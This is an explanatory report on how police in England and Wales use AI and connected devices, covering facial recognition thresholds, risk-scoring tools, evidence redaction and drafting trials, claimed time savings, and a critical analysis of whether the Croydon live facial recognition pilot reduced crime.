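# Police use of AI and connected devices for crime prevention and evidence

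## What AI and connected devices do police use, and how do they work?

Police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to compare faces, estimate risk, search video and process paperwork. Much of the data comes from connected devices such as cameras, doorbells and number-plate readers. Each of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales chooses its own tools, so a technique that is routine in Cardiff may be undergoing testing in London and not used elsewhere.

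The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for policing, says in its June 2026 factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* that AI has no universal definition, and gives two. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser defines AI as "a machine that learns, generalises, or infers meaning from input" and so reproduces or surpasses human intelligence. The general government definition, which does not compare machines with people, describes an AI system as a machine that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Software that has learned from example photographs how to tell faces apart meets both definitions, but a spreadsheet formula meets neither, because a person fixed its rule in advance.

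A connected device is a physical object that records or senses something and sends the data over a network, such as a video doorbell, a street camera or a location tag on an offender's ankle. Cameras on officers' uniforms, which record footage and sound known as body-worn video, are also connected devices. Many of these devices contain no AI. A doorbell supplies a clip, and AI is used only if someone runs a search on it. A number-plate reader processes its own images, converting a photograph of a car's plate into text that a computer can check against a list of wanted vehicles.

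### Narrow and general-purpose AI

Engineers build and test narrow AI for one defined task. The standard police example is face matching software, which estimates how alike the faces in two pictures are. Testers can count its mistakes because they can know in advance which pairs show the same person. General-purpose AI rests on large language models, which learn the statistical patterns of language from billions of documents and will attempt any task a user describes in words. An officer can paste in a witness statement and ask for a half-page summary. The model is much harder to test because nobody built it for that task and no single correct summary exists to compare its answer with.

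In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) stress that once a police force has a general-purpose model, applying it to a new task takes little more than writing an instruction, or prompt. They also warn that a product for one police task may look like narrow AI but run on a general-purpose model, in which case it keeps that model's weaknesses.

### Tools in use, on trial and proposed

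The fullest inventory comes from PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in the criminal justice system of England and Wales. In 2026 Northumbria University, which leads the project, reported 70 tools, of which 27 were live and about 34 were being trialled or piloted. Just over half of the 70 came from commercial vendors. *England and Wales*, an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, lists 27 in use and 27 trialled, with the rest experimental or of unknown status. The difference probably depends on whether experiments are counted as pilots.

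These totals count different tools and are a poor guide to how much police use them. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*, the project's interim report (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025), gave each tool one entry however many forces used it, so a face search that every force runs counts the same as an experiment in a single office. The list is surely incomplete, because it relied on published material and 16 interviews, plus a few follow-ups, and several people declined to take part. Of the 58 tools found by then, 44 served community policing and the management of known offenders and 43 served investigation (a tool can serve several stages). Two served the charging decision, one the trial and none sentencing. About a quarter of the 58 generated text or other content. Six months later, 40% of 70 tools did. Some of that rise may reflect better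 searching, but it fits the strong interest in language models that came up in the interviews.

Some crime prevention software uses records of past offences to estimate where the next ones will happen, so that supervisors can send patrols there. Other software scores individuals by their risk of offending. Some of the best-known British examples are no longer in use. Muir and O'Connell (2025) report in *Policing and Artificial Intelligence* that Kent Police used PredPol, an American product that predicts the place and time of crimes, for five years until 2018, then dropped it because of its cost. Durham Police used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) from 2016 to 2021. It sorted arrested people into low, medium and high risk of reoffending within two years, and those with a low or medium score could be offered a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution.

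Some UK police forces still score people by risk. According to Statewatch, West Yorkshire Police use Corvus IOM Case to score how likely a known offender is to reoffend, and Lincolnshire Police use CESIUM to flag children at risk of exploitation. Avon and Somerset Police describe Qlik Sense as mainly a way to visualise demand and harm, while the PROBabLE Futures researchers list it under risk prediction. Visible cameras don't rely on prediction and often don't use AI. If a camera on a pole prevents a theft, it does so because the would-be thief sees it and expects to get caught.

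Finding people is where AI has spread furthest, through three kinds of facial recognition:

- Retrospective facial recognition searches a stored image of an unknown person against a database of known faces after the event. Every force in England and Wales uses it.
- Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, the set of face images that police have chosen for that one deployment. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 of the 43 forces using it in March 2026. The Home Office is paying for 40 more vans, which Statewatch reckons will make 50, enough for one in every force.
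- Operator-initiated facial recognition runs on an officer's phone and checks somebody who cannot or will not give a name. South Wales and Gwent use it, and the Metropolitan Police is evaluating it before any wider deployment. West Yorkshire has plans for it but, as Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* records, no date.

Number-plate readers do the same job for vehicles.

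Tools for handling evidence are at different stages of use. West Midlands Police use BriefCam, which makes recorded footage searchable so that investigators do not have to watch all of it. Others have only been trialled. In 2024 Avon and Somerset Police tested Söze, which sifted the evidence in 27 complex cases, according to the AI Justice Atlas (2025), an Oxford survey. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) described tools, still under development with the American company Palantir in July 2026, that would let investigators use AI to analyse the contents of mobile phones. The government wants every force to use AI to review and summarise evidence by 2027.

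Most officers may first encounter AI in office work, though this use attracts less attention. Bedfordshire Police use software to redact (black out) personal details in files before they go to prosecutors, and a chatbot there answers about a fifth of public queries. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), a notice from November, describes AI that triages non-emergency calls, takes notes and transcribes. It also describes robotic process automation, which copies data from crime reports into police databases. Basic versions of this software follow fixed steps and learn nothing, so they are borderline under either definition of AI. Wider use of transcription and translation is at the pilot stage. The government does not currently support using AI to answer 999 emergency calls.

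### One burglary, from doorbell to case file

Suppose a man rings a doorbell, gets no reply, and breaks in at the back. The doorbell has recorded twelve seconds of his face, so the officer on the case has more to work with than a broken window and a list of missing property. To identify him, she sends a still image to a colleague trained in facial recognition.

Software first finds the face in the still, then measures its features and converts them into a template, a string of numbers representing the face. It compares this template with those of the custody photographs in the Police National Database, which forces share. POST says the database holds over 16.5 million facial records, while Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report more than 19 million photographs. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system lists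 as candidates the people who score above a set threshold, usually a number between 0 and 1.

These invented scores show how the threshold affects the results. The burglar's old custody photograph scores 0.71 against the doorbell still, and three strangers who look like him score 0.68, 0.64 and 0.61. At a threshold of 0.6, the system returns all four, three of them innocent. At 0.7, it returns only the burglar. If the doorbell picture were blurrier and his score fell to 0.66 while the others stayed the same, a threshold of 0.7 would return no one, and the officer might conclude that he had never been in custody. A threshold of 0.6 would still return him, second on the list below an innocent man.

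No threshold eliminates errors, because the similarity scores for photographs of the same person overlap with those for photographs of different people. Two photographs of one person, taken years apart in different light, can score lower than photographs of two people who look alike. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more of the people police are looking for, and lowering it does the reverse. Testers measure false matches with the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a match. Later sections give the measured rates and how they differ between groups.

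The police decide where the line goes and must take account of their duty to treat people equally, according to the UK government's public guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). The choice has been contentious. Wilding and Boffey reported that forces complained that a more accurate version of the national search gave them fewer potential suspects, and succeeded in keeping the less accurate one.

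Back at the station, the colleague who ran the search decides whether any of the candidates is the man at the door. This is human review, the rule that a person checks an AI output before anyone acts on it. The colleague sees only the listed faces, so anyone below the threshold gets no scrutiny. A reviewer may also favour the candidate ranked first, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, which can make the check less reliable than it sounds.

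If the colleague confirms a match, it goes to the investigating officer, who now has a name for the face. She can check where the man lives, whether a number-plate reader recorded his car nearby, and whether he has the stolen goods. In the factsheet version of the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the Home Office says a match is only ever "one piece of intelligence". The usual term is an investigative lead, meaning information that guides an inquiry but is not itself offered as proof. The factsheet gives the example of Phillip Thompson, who admitted burgling 79 properties after a retrospective search identified him.

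The officer then prepares a file for prosecutors, and may now have software that transcribes the householder's account, drafts a statement from it, summarises the evidence and redacts the bundle. Its output shapes what a supervisor or prosecutor reads first, and so their view of the case. Hertfordshire Constabulary has tried using a language model to draft witness statements. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) notes that every version of each statement then had to go through disclosure, the process of giving the defence the material it is entitled to see.

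The links between tools matter as much as the tools themselves. If a transcription program transcribes "he had a bar" as "he had a knife", a summary generated from that transcript will also mention a knife, and anyone who reads only the summary will have no reason to doubt it. *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues, 2026), the main report from PROBabLE Futures, treats feeding one system's output into another as a risk in its own right. Evdoxia Taka, who works on the project, told Statewatch that a tool could add something to a witness statement, making a weak case look stronger and leading to a charge where the police should have taken no further action.

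### Who decides and who oversees

The chief officer who heads each police force decides whether and how it uses a tool. Each chief officer answers to a locally elected Police and Crime Commissioner, a post that the government intends to abolish and replace. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which brings the chief officers together, has used government money to write an AI strategy and guidance on adopting AI. The College of Policing, the professional body for police, publishes that guidance and sets national standards called Authorised Professional Practice.

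The College also hosts PoliceAI, the national centre for AI in policing, which launched in June 2026 so that 43 forces do not each have to test the same product. Its laboratory will evaluate commercial and open-source models on policing tasks, and the centre will keep a public register of the tools that forces use. Its first-year priorities include assistants for case files and disclosure and the rapid analysis of CCTV. It will not run tools for day-to-day policing or decide whether using one is ethical. Those decisions stay with chief officers. A good test result from PoliceAI does not oblige a force to buy a tool, and chief officers remain responsible for what they buy.

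The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law, which covers every police use of personal data, including faces. In *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office supported responsible police use of facial recognition, provided that deployments are lawful, proportionate and transparent. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, Professor William Webster, has the narrower job of promoting police compliance with the law on DNA and fingerprints and with the code of practice for surveillance cameras. Neither office approves tools before forces buy them. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, ministers promised a new independent watchdog for police use of these technologies.

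## What demand is AI meant to relieve, and does it save police time?

The case for AI in policing is mostly about saving police time. In 2022 the Home Secretary asked the National Police Chiefs' Council to find out what was making forces less productive. Pughsley's *Policing Productivity Review* (2023) made 26 recommendations in response, which could free about 38 million hours of police time over five years. Many of them needed no AI, such as reducing police callouts to people in mental health crisis and simplifying crime recording, but the review also recommended better technology.

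### Where the hours go

Police forces record more crime than they did a decade ago, and more of it is slow to investigate. Recorded offences rose from about 4.2 million in 2014–15 to 6.6 million in 2024–25, based on adding up the figures in the National Audit Office's *Police productivity* (2025). Recorded theft barely changed, so its share fell from 42% to 27%, while recorded fraud and sexual offences both more than doubled. Better recording explains some of the rise.

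In a February 2023 Home Office survey, police officers and staff spent 65% of their time on activity not tied to a particular crime, such as patrol, training and welfare checks. Pughsley estimates that forces also take perhaps 40 million calls a year to 999 and 101. A call taker spends an average of 14 minutes recording and assessing an incident.

Recruitment has only partly helped. Officer numbers fell from about 143,000 in 2010 to 122,000 in 2018, then rose to 147,430 full-time-equivalent officers by March 2023. By then, more than a third had less than five years' service. The government expects police funding to grow by 1.7% a year in real terms until 2028–29, but the auditors think pay and inflation will probably use up the increase.

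The paperwork is heaviest when police ask the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) to decide on a charge. In four forces that Pughsley's team sampled, building a straightforward file took between 4.8 and 23 hours, averaging 14. Kent Police reported 112 hours for a child abuse file. In 2022–23 prosecutors took no further action on about 38,000 files. At 14 hours each, those files took about 532,000 hours to build. The average time from offence to charge rose from 14 days in 2016 to 44 in 2023.

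Case files have grown because there is more material to include and because the rules changed. A file sent to prosecutors in 2020 contained an average of six items of "unused" material, which the prosecution does not rely on but may have to show the defence. By 2023 the average was 16 items, with 129 pages of text and 49 minutes of audio or video. Since the end of 2020, police have had to prepare and redact much of this before a charging decision instead of after it. Software can speed up redaction, but a rule change could remove some of it. Pughsley's team recommended a legal exemption that would let police send prosecutors unredacted files and redact only after a charge. They estimated that redaction for cases that went no further took 210,000 hours a year.

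### What the Government has bought and promised

The UK government's June 2026 factsheet sets out £141 million over three years, with £115 million for AI and automation and £26 million for a national facial recognition system. PoliceAI, which has about 50 staff, gets £75 million of this. The rest pays for tools including 40 new facial recognition vans, redaction tools, and software to sort and transcribe 101 calls.

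The investment, which ministers call a record, comes to about £47 million a year. The Home Office put £105 million into police technology programmes in 2024–25 and £50 million in 2025–26, after the Treasury withdrew a four-year package worth £234 million. Those programmes also covered forensics and knife detection, so the sums are not strictly comparable, but it is hard to see a large increase.

Ministers expect PoliceAI to free six million police hours a year by 2028, according to *Government says PoliceAI could save 6 million officer hours a year* (2026), a report of the launch in the trade magazine Police Professional. The UK government's announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, promises the equivalent of 3,000 extra officers. These are probably the same estimate, since six million hours is 2,000 hours for each of 3,000 officers. Neither article explains how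 it was calculated. Across the whole service, it is about 40 hours per officer per year, which does not sound excessive, but it is hard to trace which tools would save that time.

Only the estimate for redacting video and audio can be partly traced to its source. The auditors report a Home Office figure of 11,000 days saved a month if every force adopts the tools, the factsheet gives 550 full-time posts, and the launch announcement gives a million hours a year. These figures agree if a full-time post is 240 eight-hour days a year. So redaction accounts for about a sixth of the six million hours, and the other five million must come from tools that forces are mostly still piloting.

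The redaction figure depends heavily on how long the work takes by hand. The UK government's *Creating a 60% efficiency boost for policing*, a 2025 case study, describes work with 16 forces and demonstrations of six commercial products. It estimates that redacting one hour of video currently takes nine hours on average, and puts the possible saving at up to 60%. Pughsley's team had assumed that redaction takes one and a half times the length of the recording.

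The possible saving depends heavily on which of those two rates is right. Pughsley's figures imply about 180,000 files a year, each with 49 minutes of recordings, or 147,000 hours in all. If redaction takes one and a half times the length of the recordings, it takes about 220,000 hours a year, so no software could save a million. If it takes nine times their length, the total is 1.3 million hours, and a 60% saving is about 800,000. The Home Office may reach a million by also counting recordings that police redact for other purposes. But 60% is the top of the 30–60% range that the national programme expected, according to a 2026 freedom of information reply from Devon and Cornwall Police, which described its own pilot results as very limited. The Home Office expected its 2025–26 funding to reach at most 27 of the 43 forces.

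Large estimates of the time saved can grow as people repeat them. Pughsley compared his figure of 38 million hours saved over five years to another recruitment drive of 20,000 officers. But 20,000 officers work about 38 million hours in a single year, so the saving is equivalent to about 4,000 officers over five years. The UK government's *Policing Productivity Review Government Response*, from April 2024, then gave the figure as 38 million hours "every year". The National Police Chiefs' Council has its own estimate, in *Better investing in science and technology would free up 15 million hours*.

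There are other ways to find 3,000 officers. Ministers tie some police funding to officer numbers, so forces that need to save money tend to cut civilian staff and put officers in their jobs. Pughsley's team calculated that 2,883 officers could return to the frontline if every force had as few officers in business support as the five lowest forces.

Past programmes also give reason for caution. The Home Office spent £373 million on transforming police technology between 2015–16 and 2019–20 and reported £112 million in benefits by the end of that period, against a target of £413 million. According to the National Audit Office, the Home Office still has no agreed definition of police productivity and no standard way to measure it.

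### What the trials found

The best evidence on drafting tools comes from the United States. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, transcribes audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a report, which the officer must check and approve. In Axon's publicity, an officer whose agency was testing the software said it had cut report-writing time by 82%.

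In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested whether Draft One, an AI report-writing tool, saves police time. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual, then timed 755 reports from opening the template to submission. They found no significant difference, and a further analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year found none either.

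The trial could have missed a small time saving. In the main estimate, the AI group finished reports 30 minutes sooner on average, but the margin of error was nearly 80 minutes either way because a few reports took an extremely long time. When the researchers left out the longest 5% of reports, the AI group took about three minutes longer, give or take seven. That result is consistent with a saving of four minutes on a 47-minute report, but not with a saving of 82%.

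Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons. Many officers already use templates for common incidents, and the narrative is only part of a report. Officers also have to enter details of every victim, witness, suspect and seized item. The study covered one department in 2024, and the software ran on GPT-4, an early model by today's standards. A newer model would probably write a better draft, but officers would still have to enter those details unless the product did that too.

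Police in Anchorage, Alaska, reached a similar view without a controlled experiment. They dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because reviewing its drafts used up some of the time officers saved on writing, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group critical of such tools.

The closest British equivalent is Hertfordshire's pilot of ADA, a tool that uses the audio of video calls between officers and victims of domestic abuse to draft a witness statement two or three minutes after the call. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025), an Open University study, draws on interviews with users, a comparison of AI and human statements, and performance data. The study did not assign officers at random and had few interviews and little sample data, so its evidence is weaker than the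 American trial's.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found no consistent evidence of a productivity gain. Drafting was faster, but calls ran slightly longer and checking took more time. Officers' views of the tool varied with their writing ability. Those with dyslexia or other writing difficulties reported saving more time, while experienced writers spent longer correcting the draft. Hertfordshire had also put the equivalent of two full-time officers into developing it. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird were testing the first version, and thought a second, by then ready for trials, might do much better.

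Results for redacting text look stronger. Bedfordshire Police timed a tool that highlights words an officer may need to remove, and reported time savings of 80–92%. In one example, an officer took 20 minutes to redact a phone download equivalent to 578 pages, a job that would previously have taken a couple of days. Pughsley's team applied the 80% figure to the 770,000 hours they thought investigators spent redacting text each year, and estimated a national saving of 618,000 hours. One force's measurements are weak support for a national estimate. Even Bedfordshire's expected annual saving differs between sources, with 18,900 hours in the Review and about 9,500 in a College of Policing entry.

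For calls from the public, the clearest gain comes from enhanced video response, which involves no AI and replaces a visit with a video call for suitable incidents. When Avon and Somerset Police tried it between November 2024 and February 2025, the College of Policing found that victims got a response 78.6 hours sooner than with a visit, and that cases finished more than a week earlier. Shorter waits do not necessarily mean fewer officer hours, however. BetaNews' *UK police trial AI system to support frontline officers with procedural advice* reports an estimate of 23,000 hours saved a year, projected from Humberside Police's pilot of an AI assistant that answers officers' questions about procedure. The government has funded AI to triage 101 calls since 2024–25, but its factsheet gives no time saving for it.

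### When the saving disappears

An example with invented numbers helps explain the drafting trials. A tool saves an officer 25 minutes of writing on each witness statement, but the officer then has to check the draft. One draft in four contains an error that takes 16 minutes to correct, which averages four minutes per statement. One statement in ten goes on to prosecutors, and the extra versions take half an hour to log and redact, which averages three minutes per statement. The columns differ only in how carefully the officer checks.

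| Minutes per statement | Quick check | Longer check | Replay of the whole interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing time saved | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Checking | −12 | −18 | −25 |
| Correcting errors | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Extra disclosure work | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Net saving | 6 | 0 | −7 |
| Over 10,000 statements | 1,000 hours saved | nothing saved | about 1,170 hours lost |

A force producing 10,000 statements a year gains about half a post if officers check each statement quickly, but loses more than half a post if they replay each 25-minute interview in full. Time spent checking reduces the saving, so a force that holds officers to a savings target also presses them to check less. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird worried about this because the errors most likely to remain are small ones that a hurried officer would not notice.

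Only about 11% of the domestic abuse referrals to Hertfordshire's video team became cases for prosecutors, so a tool that speeds up statements affects only a small part of the team's work.

AI is more likely to save police time on redacting video than on drafting witness statements, because checking redacted footage is quick compared with redacting it by hand. If an hour of footage takes nine hours to redact manually and software cuts that by 60%, the remaining 3.6 hours are enough to watch the recording three times. Checking a draft witness statement properly can take nearly as long as writing it.

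### How tools add work

Some police technology, most clearly body-worn cameras, creates the work that other police technology is supposed to relieve. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) cites a year-long randomised trial in London in which 814 officers made 48,281 recordings totalling 12,212 hours, or about 15 hours per officer, in clips averaging 15 minutes. Officers reported that prosecutors and the investigators who took over their cases often could not view the footage. The Metropolitan Police then announced plans to buy around 20,000 cameras. If those cameras recorded at the same rate, they would produce some 300,000 hours of footage a year, and watching all of it once would occupy more than 150 people full-time.

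Nobody watches all the footage, and most of it probably doesn't need watching. But police have to find and review any footage relevant to a case, describe it for the defence and often redact it. They have to do the same with doorbell clips that neighbours hand in.

AI could help police review body-worn video. The systems that Mustafa and Husain tested processed a minute of footage in under 39 seconds, but they also reported events that the footage did not support, so a person would still have to check the results. An AI summary may also become another document to disclose. In Hertfordshire, each case sent to prosecutors was likely to involve at least three extra documents.

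Tools that find people add a different kind of work. An alert from a facial recognition van is only useful if an officer stops somebody, and an arrest leads to more custody work and paperwork. The police chiefs counted an average of 60 arrests a month in 2024 across the three forces then using live facial recognition. If every arrest needed a new pre-charge file taking 14 hours, the files would take 840 hours a month. The true figure is surely lower, because some of those people were already wanted in cases with a file. Most people would call this work worth doing, but it does not save police time.

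Faster police work can also just move the delay to the courts. In August 2023 more than 400,000 cases were waiting for a court hearing, and the Crown Court backlog was the highest on record. Sending prosecutors better files sooner would do little for a victim whose trial is still a year away.

### Better investigations

Supporters of these tools can reasonably reply that the benefit is finding evidence earlier, before a suspect disappears or a victim gives up, and that hours saved are the wrong measure. The government's launch announcement describes a kidnapping case in which AI reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours and helped to produce an early guilty plea. Watching all of it would have taken one officer 100 working days. No team would have done that, so the tool let investigators search footage they would otherwise have sampled or ignored, rather than saving them 797 hours of work.

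The strongest argument for AI here is that it could reduce delays. Pughsley's team cite evidence that slow cases lead victims and witnesses to withdraw, so a tool that saved no officer time could still be worth buying if it led to earlier charges. Drafting tools may also have benefits besides saving time. Adams and colleagues think supervisors might send back fewer reports, and Walley and Glasspoole-Bird saw a chance for officers to concentrate on the witness instead of taking notes.

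There is little evidence yet that any of this happens. The kidnapping is a single case that the government chose to publicise, with no account of what the software missed or how a similar inquiry went without it. The Manchester trial measured only time. Hertfordshire's evaluators said later studies should examine guilty pleas, returned files and the number of prosecutions.

The College of Policing's *Evaluation of enhanced video response* measured investigative standards, victim satisfaction, arrests and days to outcome as well as response times. PoliceAI could do the same for its tool for preparing and checking case files, by comparing pilot forces with similar forces that do not have it yet. It would need to start soon, because the pilots run over 2026–27 in up to ten forces and the national rollout is planned for 2027.

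## How can anyone tell whether facial recognition or crime prediction prevents crime?

Researchers can't count the crimes that a camera prevented, so they estimate how much crime there would have been without it (the counterfactual) and compare that with how much there was. Most arguments about whether police technology prevents crime are about how good that estimate is.

### What counts as proof

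Comparing crime with the previous year's figure is the easiest way to estimate a system's effect, but it can be badly misleading because crime might have fallen anyway. Suppose recorded crime in a town centre falls from 1,000 offences to 900 after cameras are installed, while crime in a similar town centre without cameras falls from 1,000 to 920 over the same period. Crime in the first town centre would probably have fallen by about 80 offences without the cameras, which leaves a reduction of about 20 that can be attributed to them. This estimate is sound only if crime in both places would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is easier to believe if their figures moved together for several years beforehand.

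Crime in a hotspot also tends to fall without any intervention. Police choose sites where crime has recently been high, and part of any peak is chance, so the next count is usually closer to the average. This effect, called regression to the mean, can make almost any measure look effective if police introduce it when crime is at its peak.

Cameras may also push crime into nearby streets, so researchers check for this displacement by counting offences there too. It doesn't always happen. Intermittent police crackdowns in Fortaleza, Brazil, cut violent crime by 35% with no sign of displacement to other places or times, according to *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025). Offenders may have found it hard to predict where the police would be next.

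The most reliable design is a randomised trial, which gives the tool to places chosen at random and compares them with the rest. With enough places, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, but with only six places they may differ.

In 1997 Lawrence Sherman and colleagues at the University of Maryland ranked these designs in a report for the US Congress. Their Maryland Scientific Methods Scale has five levels:

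- **Level 1:** a single snapshot, such as a finding that streets with cameras have less crime than streets without.
- **Level 2:** crime before and after in the place that got the tool, with no comparable place that did not.
- **Level 3:** crime before and after in a place with the tool and in a comparable place without it.
- **Level 4:** the same comparison across several places of each kind, with statistical allowance for other influences on crime.
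- **Level 5:** random assignment of places or people to get the tool or go without.

Sherman's team required at least two studies at level 3 or above, with most of the other evidence agreeing, before saying that something worked.

The Maryland scale grades only a study's design. The College of Policing's online Crime Reduction Toolkit uses a broader framework, EMMIE, which Shane Johnson, Nick Tilley and Kate Bowers of University College London published in 2015. The letters stand for effect (how much crime changed), mechanism (how the measure works), moderators (where and for whom it works), implementation (what it takes to carry out) and economic cost. The toolkit uses EMMIE to grade reviews of many studies, but the five headings are also useful for assessing a single pilot.

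### The Croydon pilot

From October 2025 to March 2026 the Metropolitan Police (the Met) ran live facial recognition from cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at either end of Croydon's high street. Until then its cameras had usually been on vans. Officers switched the fixed cameras on only when colleagues were on the street to respond to alerts. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 24 operations, 173 arrests and one false alert, and a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared with the same months a year earlier.

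At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests would take about 101 hours, or just over four hours per operation. The cameras were therefore on for about 2% of the 4,368 hours in those six months. They may have deterred some people even when switched off, since passers-by might not have known they were off.

A fall since last year with no comparison area is level 2 evidence. The Met's announcement also doesn't define "the area". The Metropolitan Police's interim statement, *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon*, gave a 12% fall for Fairfield, the ward that includes the town centre. *Crime in Fairfield* (2025), from CrimeRadar, a website that republishes official police data, allows a rough check. Its counts include antisocial behaviour.

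| Month | Fairfield, a year earlier | Fairfield | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (before the pilot) | 1,491 | 1,326 | −11.1% |
| September 2025 (before the pilot) | 1,315 | 1,261 | −4.1% |
| October 2025 | 1,351 | 1,210 | −10.4% |
| November 2025 | 1,186 | 1,180 | −0.5% |
| January 2026 | 1,196 | 1,162 | −2.8% |
| February 2026 | 1,121 | 1,067 | −4.8% |
| March 2026 | 1,263 | 1,268 | +0.4% |

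The count fell by 3.8% over the five pilot months in the table, which omits December. The December count would have had to fall by more than 40% to bring the total fall to the Met's 10.5%, so the Met presumably counted a different area or different offences. Antisocial behaviour does not explain the gap, because the count without it fell by 3.6% from November to March, also excluding December.

Crime in the ward was already falling before the pilot. In August and September it was 7.8% lower than a year earlier, about twice the fall during the pilot. October, the pilot month with the largest fall, was also compared with the highest year-earlier figure, which suggests some regression to the mean. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 8% between two months of about 1,200 offences each. Over a longer period, crime in the ward looks flat, with 3,535 offences in the first three months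 of 2024, 3,580 in 2025 and 3,497 in 2026.

Crime also fell more widely. The Greater London Authority reports that recorded offences across London fell by 3% in the year to March 2026. Croydon Council's *Mobile CCTV cameras deployed to fight antisocial behaviour* reports a 4.1% fall in Croydon borough in 2025. Westminster had a much larger fall without fixed facial recognition cameras. The Metropolitan Police's *Neighbourhood crime significantly falls in London, after Met boosts local policing* reports that neighbourhood crime there, which covers offences such as robbery, burglary and theft from the person, fell by 36% in the year to June 2026. The Met attributes this to a crackdown that included far more patrols, though it also uses facial recognition vans in London.

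The pilot's most promising figures are for violence against women and girls. The Met says these offences fell by 21% in the area, while across London sexual offences rose by 5.3% and stalking and harassment by 14.3%. The categories don't match exactly, and the Met published only a percentage for the fall. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) noted that the force gave no evidence linking the fall to the cameras.

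It is hard to say whether crime moved elsewhere. In the nearby ward of South Croydon, offences in October, January, February and March rose by 16% overall, from 1,018 to 1,184. But CrimeRadar's *Crime in South Croydon* (2025) shows that offences were already up 44.5% in September, before the pilot started, so something other than the pilot was probably involved.

Police also made other changes in the town centre. *Croydon town centre policing update* (Dillon, 2026), the local superintendent's account of the first three months of 2026, describes hotspot patrols, work on prolific offenders and high-profile warrants alongside the cameras. Dillon says these methods prevent crime as well as displacing it, but gives no figures that would separate their effects. Police had also used facial recognition the year before. Deployments in Croydon led to 133 arrests in 2024, according to EC1 Echo's *Doubts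 cast over success of Met Police's Live Facial Recognition technology*. At best, the pilot therefore compares fixed cameras with occasional van deployments.

The Met has not published figures for a similar town centre. It would need one that its vans rarely visited, which may be hard to find in London. Because the cameras were on for only 24 operations, the force could instead have listed suitable days in advance, picked some at random for the operations, and compared crime on those days with crime on the rest. Twenty-four operations would probably be too few to detect a modest effect, but a year or two of operations across several sites might be enough.

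In January 2026 the Met promised an evaluation of the pilot in the coming months, but since then it seems to have published nothing fuller than its May announcement. In June the force said it would put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* cites Croydon's arrests and its fall in crime together as the reason. The economic evidence that EMMIE calls for is also missing. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, has asked the Met to publish the full cost of its deployments.

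### Arrests, dangerous people and fewer crimes

Supporters of live facial recognition make three different claims, which they often combine: that it leads to more arrests, that it takes dangerous people off the streets, and that it reduces crime. In July 2026 the London Assembly called it a tool to "identify wanted offenders, protect vulnerable people and prevent crime". *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists narrower declared aims, finding wanted people and safeguarding.

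There is good evidence that the cameras led to more arrests. One woman arrested in Croydon had been wanted since 2004 for missing a court date, and officers were very unlikely to have found her that week without the cameras. Others might have been caught anyway, such as a man wanted for a rape reported only months earlier, so 173 is an upper limit on the extra arrests. The Met says the fixed cameras more than halved the average time to locate a wanted person compared with vans. But they scanned about 2,700 people for each arrest, compared with about 970 for Croydon's deployments in 2024.

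The people arrested varied in how dangerous they were. Thirty-seven of the 173 arrests were for breaching court-imposed conditions. Three men whose sentences the Met publicised were jailed for 18 months, six months and four months. POST reports that the Met made 962 arrests from 2,067 correct alerts in 2024–25. Some of the other alerts led to checks on people under restrictions. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions.

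The Metropolitan Police argues in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) that arrests should count as prevention because wanted people might otherwise have stayed at large and harmed someone. Its most persuasive example is from Denmark Hill in January 2025, where a van's cameras picked out a 73-year-old registered sex offender. Officers found him with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order, and he later got two years in prison. Most people would not need a comparison area to accept that this stop protected a child.

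But cases like this don't produce a measurable fall in crime across a town centre. If the Met's area was Fairfield ward, a 10.5% fall would be about 770 fewer offences in six months, or more than four for every person arrested. The arrests were spread over the pilot, so on average only about three months remained after each one. Arrests alone could explain the fall only if each person had been committing roughly 18 recorded offences a year in that ward and had gone straight into custody. A few prolific shoplifters do offend that often, but a typical person on a watchlist surely doesn't. Most of the fall must have come from deterrence, other policing or something unconnected to the police.

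In the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), Garbett says the Met claims success while withholding the data others would need to check it. Comer-Schwartz, the deputy mayor for policing, replied in April 2026 that the force publishes the location, alerts and arrests for every deployment. Those records are enough to check the claim about arrests, but testing whether deployments prevent crime requires crime figures for the same hours and streets, and for similar streets without cameras.
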